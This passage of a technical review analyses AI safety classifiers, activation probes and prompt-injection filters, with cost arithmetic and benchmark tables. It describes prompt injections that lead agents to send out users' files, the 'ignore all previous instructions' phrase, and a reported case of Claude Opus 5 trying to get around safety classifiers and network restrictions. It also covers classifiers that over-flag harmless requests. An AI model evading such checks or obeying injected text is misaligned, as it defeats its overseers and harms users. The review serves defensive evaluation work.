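On the average exchange, using a large model accounts for most of the cost, and written reasoning adds only 11 percentage points. On the short exchange, the reasoning triples the cost. The reasoning also delays the verdict by about 250 tokens, so checking an answer after every token is impractical.

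The extra spending did not improve protection in this test. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the instructed versions and refused less of the ordinary traffic. But an instructed classifier is easier to change, because the developer only has to edit the prompt.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks got past the earlier design because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. Such attacks also make the chat model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

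The new design replaces the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more computation than Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction of the earlier system because it checks answers with a larger, Haiku-sized model.

Answers made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 counts, too few to account for an increase that large. The 2026 figures must come from different traffic or a different way of counting, so multiplying percentages from the two papers would be a mistake.

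To compare robustness, Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the earlier system's, but the difference could be due to chance. If the systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

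### The cost of a cascade

To lower the cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a cascade. Let $c_1$ be the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $p$ the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. An exchange that stops at the first stage costs $c_1$, and one that goes on costs $c_1 + c_2$. The average is

$$(1-p)\,c_1 + p\,(c_1 + c_2) = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Take an invented case in which the first stage costs 1% as much as the chat model and the second costs 50%. If 5% of exchanges go to the second stage, the overhead is 1% + 5% × 50% = 3.5% of the chat model's cost. It rises with the escalated share:

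| Share escalated | Overhead relative to the chat model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 98% | 50% |

The cascade uses as much compute as running the second stage on everything only when the first stage escalates 98% of exchanges. Hardware bought for an overhead of 3.5% would be too small at a much lower share, for example if a new group of customers doubled the escalated share. A chemical supplier whose users triggered the first stage in 40% of exchanges would have an overhead of 21%.

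Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The second stage was a new exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage was a model that cost about a third as much to run. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The cascade can tolerate that many false alarms in the first stage because escalated exchanges are checked again rather than refused.

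By this arithmetic, the first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, which matches the paper's figure. Escalating less traffic would therefore have saved little, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

### Probes on the model's own activations

The cheaper first stage is an activation probe. As a chat model processes a token, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations. RDE uses the same kind of by-product from BERT. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to estimate the probability of harm at token $t$:

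$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations of all layers, $W$ and $b$ are the learned parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

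The probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, and much of a harmful exchange can be innocent text. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. They then weight each position's loss by its averaged score $\bar{z}_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

They set $\tau$ to 1, so if three positions have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last receives 98.7% of the weight. A harmless opening to a harmful answer therefore has almost no effect on training, while a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty. At run time, the probe uses a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

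Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small language model used as the first stage of the earlier cascade and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

A weighted average of the scores from the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than either score alone, because their errors were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. The weights for this comparison were chosen on the test set, but equal weights did nearly as well.

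As with other white-box detectors, only whoever runs the chat model can use a probe, and a new model needs a new one.

### The production system

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted sum of their scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). The table gives computation as a percentage of the reconstructed earlier system's, and refusals as a share of all queries from real users.

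| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million red-teaming queries | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, two separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system thus needs about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and about one-eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Its 3.5% is a share of the computation the earlier classifiers needed. The invented example has the same figure by coincidence, but its baseline was the chat model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the chat model's computation if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

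The cascade formula reproduces the 3.5%. The earlier cascade cost 27.8% as much as the earlier system. If that is 43% of the cost of running its second stage on all traffic, then running that stage on everything would cost about 64% as much as the earlier system. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64% is 3.5%. Nearly all the cost now comes from escalated exchanges, so escalating twice as many would nearly double it.

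By the same calculation, the cascade accounts for only part of the 40-fold saving. Newer models and better software had already reduced the cost of an exchange classifier from 150% to about 64%, a factor of 2.3, though the paper gives this factor as three. Using the probe as a first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 18.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic reports. The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the reconstructed earlier system. Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop instead uses the 0.38% reported in 2025 as the baseline. The cascade of two language models refused less than the final system, at 0.036%, and the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR 2026 conference website presents that cascade as the production-grade system.

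The 0.05% refusal rate, or 500 refusals per million queries, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025 to the start of January 2026. It includes everything the system flagged, so some refusals may have been of real attacks, although most were probably false alarms if attacks are rare.

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the final system after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries. One vulnerability is again too few for a firm comparison with the earlier system, but the three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier one. If all were equally robust, a result this favourable to the newer designs would occur about 4% of the time. The questions and rewards changed between campaigns, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

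Bounty programmes can also miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. The participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes and long prompts

Research on Google's Gemini models supports Anthropic's results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work led Google to deploy such probes in Gemini. They estimate that monitoring all traffic with a language model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. Their best probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

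Their cascade uses two thresholds. It allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's system escalates every high-scoring prompt, which costs more to run but allows the second stage to correct false alarms with very high scores.

The Google cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone when it escalated about 8% of prompts, though the margins of error are wide. A version that cost roughly one fiftieth as much as Flash also made fewer errors than Flash. If the probe is nearly free, that cost is equivalent to escalating about 2% of prompts of average length.

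Long prompts caused the most trouble. Some probes average their scores over all tokens, and if 20 tokens in a 20,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up a thousandth of the average. Kramár and colleagues instead let each of several scoring functions $v_h$ pick the token with the highest score, and add up these maxima:

$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$. A harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one, so developers can train on short prompts. Training on long prompts to reach similar results cost more than ten times as much.

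Kramár and colleagues at Google also report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their result is a reason for caution about relying on Anthropic's argument that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output, although it concerns different probes and a different kind of misuse.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

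Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. The others include a bug bounty programme, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and controls on who can be exempted from the classifiers. With these in place, Anthropic considers the risk of a catastrophe from known types of weapon low but not negligible.

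The cybersecurity safeguards allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, a probe in these safeguards checks all traffic and escalates to a trained language-model classifier, as in the January paper.

The system card also reports a problem that a sentiment classifier doesn't have: while working inside Anthropic, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

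OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite its 2025 system cards, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a more compute-intensive one then checks the conversations that are. This kind of topic filter escalates ordinary biology lessons as well as attacks, so the compute the cascade uses depends heavily on what users talk about.

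False alarms became a commercial problem with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and that they sometimes flagged harmless requests. When the safeguards flag a biology question, the service switches to a less capable model instead of refusing.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

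A change in the rules can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities. The figure therefore overstates how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Percentage reductions also don't show how often the classifiers still interrupt people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives one of the few before-and-after rates: the safety classifiers' trigger rate on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%. The lower rate is still a hundred times the 0.05% measured on ordinary Claude traffic, so a developer with specialised users can't predict from the average rate how many of them the classifiers will interrupt.

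## Small filters for instructions hidden in text that agents read

A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to find. The agent may obey them, for instance by sending its user's files to whoever planted them.

Constitutional Classifiers detect prohibited topics, but an injected instruction can be about anything. "Forward this invoice to Anna" is harmless coming from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page. Developers can place a filter between the agent and its tools to screen each page, email or database record before the agent reads it. Unlike an activation probe, the filter doesn't need access to the model's internal activations, so it also works with models that developers can use only through an API.

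### A classifier, a rewriter and a sentence filter

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier from Meta that looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of a set of security tools for agents. The first version also tried to detect subtler diversions, but it flagged too much harmless text because it had no information about what the user wanted. When Prompt Guard 2 flags a page, LlamaFirewall drops the whole page.

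*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how narrow Prompt Guard 2's scope is. The filter cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1% when the injected text began with a demand to ignore all previous instructions, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when the text contained just the injected instruction.

The filter comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named after the millions of parameters in the main part of each network. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gives the full sizes as 279 million and 71 million parameters, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes and 280 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Meta suggests the smaller one for English text on limited hardware on its *Prompt Guard* page.

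Wang and colleagues built their own filter, DataFilter, by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to take the user's request and a text, and reproduce the text without the injected instructions. The filter needs the request because some instructions belong in a text, such as the items on a to-do list. An early version that didn't receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, but it did so by deleting everything that resembled an instruction.

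In August 2026, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, introduced CAD, which deletes suspicious sentences and keeps the rest. For a request $q$ and a text $s$, it describes each sentence $s_j$ by two lists of numbers:

$$x_j = \big(\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi([q;s]) - \phi([q;s_{-j}])\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a public encoder that turns any text into 1,024 numbers, and $s_{-j}$ is the text without the sentence. The first list represents the sentence alone. The second measures how much the representation of the request and text together changes when the sentence is removed, much as WDR measures the effect of removing a word. A small network then estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5. Developers train only this network, which has about 560,000 parameters based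 on its published dimensions.

### Fifty documents, fifty calls or more

A user's request is usually one short text, but the agent may read dozens of documents to carry it out. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a document of $T_i$ tokens needs at least $\lceil T_i/512 \rceil$ calls, and the total is

$$\sum_i \left\lceil \frac{T_i}{512} \right\rceil$$

Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives the time per call on an A100 graphics card. The other columns show that time multiplied by the number of calls, assuming the calls run one after another.

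| Version | One call | Request only | 50 documents of up to 512 tokens | 50 documents of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22M | 19.3 ms | 0.02 s | 1.0 s | 3.9 s |
| 86M | 92.4 ms | 0.09 s | 4.6 s | 18.5 s |

Each 2,000-token document takes four calls, so the last column covers 200 calls. Meta recommends checking the pieces of a long text in parallel. With enough hardware, this would cut the 18.5 seconds to 4.6. An agent that fetches all 50 documents together could save more time, but one that chooses each document after reading the previous one has to wait for each document's check in turn.

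Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page lists a price of $0.03 per million tokens, so these 100,000 tokens would cost 0.3 cents to process.

Larger filters take longer to run. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports 2.15 seconds per prediction for a guard model with four billion parameters and 3.24 seconds for one with eight billion. At one prediction per page, checking 50 pages would take about 108 seconds with the smaller model and 162 seconds with the larger one.

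DataFilter writes out every text it passes on, token by token, so it would generate up to 100,000 tokens for the 50 long documents. Wang and colleagues estimate from the speeds of commercial services that it adds 4.0% to the time of an AgentDojo task with GPT-5.1 and 17.5% with GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues timed whole tasks, those with DataFilter took 2.25 times as long on AgentDojo and 3.20 times as long on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks. Slower hardware than commercial services use may explain part of the gap.

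In the same test, tasks took about 1.2 times as long with Prompt Guard 2. With CAD, they took 0.91 times as long on AgentDojo and 1.05 times as long on AgentDyn, which Liu and colleagues describe as essentially no overhead. But tasks on AgentDojo took 0.76 times as long with Spotlighting, a defence that only adds markers around untrusted text, so differences of this size may reflect variation in the agent's own running time.

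CAD could also be much slower on long pages. For a text of $n$ sentences, it needs $2n+1$ encodings, of which $n+1$ cover all or nearly all of the text. A 50-sentence page takes 101 encodings, and 50 such pages take 5,050. Doubling a page's length at least quadruples the work, as it does with WDR.

### CAD against ten other defences

Liu and colleagues tested CAD and ten other defences with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool output. PromptLocate and Segment try to find and remove the injected passage. PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers like Prompt Guard 2. Progent and DRIFT mainly restrict what the agent may do.

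The static attack uses the same wording against every defence, unlike the adaptive attacks. These are the AgentDojo results, in percent, averaged over the banking, messaging and travel tasks:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, static | Tasks completed, adaptive | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
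| Sandwich | 59.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 36.9 |
| Spotlighting | 58.9 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 49.7 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 12.8 | 33.8 |
| PromptLocate | 60.5 | 41.2 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 21.0 |
| Segment | 57.1 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 53.8 | 22.9 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 31.2 | 45.9 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
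| DRIFT | 49.1 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Prompt Guard 2 helped little against static or adaptive attacks. DataFilter stopped almost four fifths of the static attacks but about a third of the adaptive ones. CAD stopped all the static attacks and most of the adaptive ones. Progent did about as well as CAD against adaptive attacks and completed more tasks when there was no attack, but tasks took 2.11 times as long.

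The adaptive attacks weren't always harder to stop than the static attack. They succeeded less often even without a defence, and Segment seems to work much better against them. An operator comparing these defences should therefore judge each one by the worse of its two figures.

An AI model wrote CAD's training data from examples in the same three parts of AgentDojo. AgentDyn has tools and tasks that this data did not cover.

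| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, static | Tasks completed, adaptive | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| Sandwich | 53.3 | 38.6 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Spotlighting | 36.7 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 47.3 | 34.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 40.0 | 33.1 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
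| PromptLocate | 48.3 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| Segment | 28.3 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 45.4 | 32.0 |
| PIGuard | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| DRIFT | 18.3 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 36.7 | 27.3 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

Here DataFilter lost nearly all its protection under adaptive attack. Only CAD, Progent and DRIFT kept attack success near or below 10% in both columns. When there was no attack, CAD completed at least twice as many tasks as either of the other two.

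That lead may be partly due to chance. Raising CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it delete fewer sentences, which should leave more tasks intact, but task completion without an attack fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. At a threshold of 0.25, it was 18.3%. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so different outcomes on a few of them can move the result by several points.

The same doubt applies to the evidence that context helps. CAD's task completion rate on AgentDyn fell to 28.3% without the user's request and to 16.7% without the surrounding sentences. Changing the threshold caused a larger drop than removing the user's request.

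CAD's developers ran this comparison themselves. Vorobeychik also helped create AgentDyn, and he and Ma helped create *AutoDojo* (2026), the source of the adaptive attacks. But DataFilter's developers found the same weakness in their own filter. In Wang and colleagues' test with the strongest available adaptive attack, 83% of attempts succeeded against DataFilter and 94% against Prompt Guard 2.

### How much does Prompt Guard 2 help?

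Three teams tested the 86M version or its standard release on AgentDojo with the same type of attack, and their results differ widely. The rows show, in order, results from Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage without and then with the filter.

| Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs of ten models | 17.6 / 7.5 | 47.7 / 47.0 |
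| GPT-4o | 42.2 / 25.9 | 81.4 / 71.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 / 56.1 | 65.8 / 62.6 |

Meta's method was the most favorable to the filter. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the filter over recordings and counted an attack as stopped even if the filter flagged something only after the attack had succeeded, which would be too late in a live test.

The results also depend on the threshold. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, and so does the AgentDyn implementation that *RAISED* (2026) follows. When Meta instead chose a threshold that reduced the number of completed tasks by 3%, the 86M version prevented 81.2% of attacks.

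The most independent evidence comes from Liu, who is not one of CAD's developers. Liu compared fifteen detectors on the tool outputs that agents would receive on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the 86M version caught 69% to 79% of injections on AgentDojo and 58% on τ-bench. These figures are probably higher than they would be in real use, because Liu set the threshold on the test data and used only static attacks.

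Liu tested two general language models that received both the user's request and the tool output, but did not test CAD or DataFilter. The two models caught 55% to 64% of AgentDojo injections, fewer than Prompt Guard 2, which did not receive the request. Giving a model the user's request is evidently not enough to make it a good filter.

Meta addresses the narrow scope of Prompt Guard 2 with a second tool, AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to compare each of the agent's actions with the user's request. On the recorded runs, it lowered attack success to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. Two checks in a published example took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. The number of checks depends on how many actions the agent takes, not on the length of the documents it reads.

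### Useful work lost to false alarms

When a filter wrongly drops a document, the agent may be unable to finish its task. Liu reports that PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a tool output that read only "Password updated." PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including at least one in 59.8% of tasks. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 each flagged a harmless output in at most 2.1% of tasks.

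The more documents an agent reads, the more likely even an accurate filter is to drop a harmless one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, the chance that it drops at least one of 50 is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%.

Many harmless pages also contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. The team built such instructions into every task, which helps explain why agents using the PIGuard and ProtectAI filters completed so few tasks. Some of the team had developed PIGuard.

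CAD's developers could make the filter more secure only by reducing the number of tasks agents completed. One version trained on paraphrased attacks reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but without an attack, agents using it completed 41.7% of AgentDojo tasks and just 3.3% of AgentDyn tasks. A milder version reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 3.8%, and agents using it completed 50.5% of tasks there.

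A better filter can avoid much of the loss in completed tasks. *CT0* (2026) compared two guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With one guard, 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With the other, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

A filter is harder to justify when the agent's own model already resists most attacks. *AutoDojo* reports that static attacks on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro agent succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced this rate to zero, but it also cut task completion without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with PIGuard in place, more often than static attacks had without it.

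## Running a detector in service: false alarms, upkeep and new weaknesses

Running time is often the smaller part of a detector's cost. A person or another system must respond to every alarm, and when nearly all the texts a service receives are clean, even a good detector's alarms are mostly false.

### One real attack in a hundred alarms

When Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG's News, it caught 97.5% of TextFooler's attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. Suppose a service receives a million texts and one in 1,000 is adversarial. A detector with those rates would catch 975 of the 1,000 attacks but also flag 99,900 of the 999,000 clean texts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

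On a test set that is half adversarial, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are adversarial, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When attacks are rare, $P$ depends mostly on how $f$ compares with $\pi$. The table keeps the detection rate at 97.5% and changes only the false positive rate:

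| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 975 | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 975 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 975 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 975 | 100 | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half the alarms are real. Some classifiers can reach that rate, since Anthropic's production system refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries. But a stricter threshold also misses more attacks, so there would be fewer than 975 real alarms. With false positives held to 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDB and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2. Mozes and colleagues conclude that it can catch a useful share of attacks without raising too many false alarms. In the service above, however, even the 1% setting would produce 9,990 false alarms and at most 900 real ones.

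False alarms were already a concern in network security in 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his paper and finds that researchers still have no clear idea of how low that rate must be.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands. When the developers checked their models for false positives, intending to adjust them, they found far more than they had expected. They still advise against tightening the models too far, because they consider a missed attack worse than extra work for analysts.

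For WDR, Mosca and colleagues suggest a lower threshold where a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. But the rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a lower threshold adds for each extra attack it catches. In the million-text service, lowering WDR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would catch 32 more attacks and add about 72,000 false alarms, or some 2,200 for each extra attack caught.

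The area under the ROC curve (AUC) stays the same however rare attacks are, so it can't show what share of a detector's alarms will be false when attacks are rare. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits unbalanced data better. This second measure helps only if the test set contains a realistic share of attacks.

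The definition of "false positive rate" also needs checking. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses the term for the share of flagged texts that are actually normal. By that definition, the detector in the example would have a rate of 9% on a balanced test set and 99% in service, although it wrongly flags the same share of clean texts in both.

False positive rates may also exceed 10% when people other than a detector's developers measure them. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, ran WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on unaltered texts with several classifiers. On AG's News, the detectors wrongly flagged between 10% and 20% of the texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rates ranged from 9% for FGWS with RoBERTa to 45% for WDR with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

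### Reviewing, rejecting or repairing

If a moderator needs 30 seconds to check a flagged text, checking the 100,875 alarms in the first row of the table would take 841 hours, or about 52 minutes for each real attack among them. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, RTD-Guard and the classifier together would process all one million texts in about four hours on one graphics card. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, review would take 16 hours. An operator choosing between detectors may therefore save far more time by lowering the false positive rate than by cutting a few milliseconds per text.

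Reviewers make mistakes as well. Rusert showed three annotators a set of texts with the classifier's and detector's labels, and asked whether an attacker had modified each text. The majority agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts but on only 67% of those attacked with PWWS. There were only 40 texts of each kind, but the result suggests that reviewers would dismiss some correct alarms.

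Rejecting every flagged text needs no moderators, but it would turn away one clean text in ten, or 102 clean texts for every attack stopped. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 102 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a clean text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack would need to do only about as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If an AI agent depends on the flagged text, rejecting it can also stop a whole task.

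Automatic repair keeps the service running but can put wrong labels on clean texts. After EDIT repaired wrongly flagged clean texts, the classifier labelled only 69% of them correctly. If that share held here, about 31,000 clean texts would be mislabelled, while at most 975 attacked ones would be corrected. The classifier would have mislabelled some of the 31,000 without repair, but this is still a poor trade.

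Recording which users trigger alarms could help more than any of these. An ordinary user has a one in ten chance of a false alarm on each text, so one alarm means little. If errors were independent, the chance of false alarms on five texts in a row would be one in 100,000. They aren't fully independent, because one person's vocabulary or dialect may trigger the detector repeatedly. An operator should therefore treat a run of alarms as a reason to review an account, not as proof of an attack.

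### Thresholds that fail on new text

The false positive rate also depends on the data used to set the threshold. Tuck and Verma set the sharpness detector's threshold on one collection of reviews and used it on another. Its F1 fell from 0.913 on Yelp to 0.755 on IMDB, and from 0.886 to 0.765 in the other direction. The typical sharpness of clean text evidently differs between the collections, so one fixed threshold can't suit both. GPS, which learns a pattern instead of a single threshold, lost almost nothing going from Yelp to IMDB but about five points in the other direction.

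Detectors for attacks on chat models and agents have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of language models, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test texts come from the same collections. Fomin then withheld each collection in turn from training and tested the classifier on it, and the AUC for the pooled results fell to 0.912.

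The effect on false alarms was much larger for some collections. At the same threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in a withheld set of general questions and 17.4% in a withheld set of Enron business emails. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the Enron emails when its training data included others from the company.

Fomin traces part of the problem to how researchers assemble the data. Some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier can score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A second classifier, using the same activations, identified the collection with 89% accuracy. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

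Ready-made detectors also come with very different settings. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of Fomin's harmless texts, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2%. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

An operator can avoid the worst of this by setting the threshold on clean texts from its own service. This requires no examples of attacks, but it does require many clean texts. An operator that sees no false alarms in 3,000 clean texts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Most of Mosca and colleagues' test sets held 500 texts, half of them clean, so one false alarm changed the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points. Tests of that size can't show whether a detector has a low enough false-alarm rate for a service where attacks are rare.

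### Keeping two models in step

Other settings besides the threshold can go out of date. A detector that measures a classifier's reactions may need new data or retraining when the classifier changes. Mosca and colleagues trained WDR on DistilBERT's reactions to film reviews and then used it to protect other models. F1 was 92.4 with BERT but about 84 with an LSTM and with a convolutional network. The detector may therefore need only a check if the new classifier is closely related to the old one, but it probably needs retraining if the new classifier is a different type of network.

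Retraining a detector doesn't guarantee its old performance, either. Fomin trained the same kind of classifier separately on the activations of several language models. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out collection of injected instructions when trained on activations from one of Meta's Llama models, but none when trained on those from a smaller model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

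Some mismatches between a detector and its classifier produce no error message. RDE compares each text with stored vectors from the classifier, so if the classifier were updated but the stored vectors were not, RDE would compare new vectors with old ones and still return a score. The safest practice is to release the classifier, detector, stored data and threshold together under one version number, and to rerun a fixed set of clean and attacked texts after each change.

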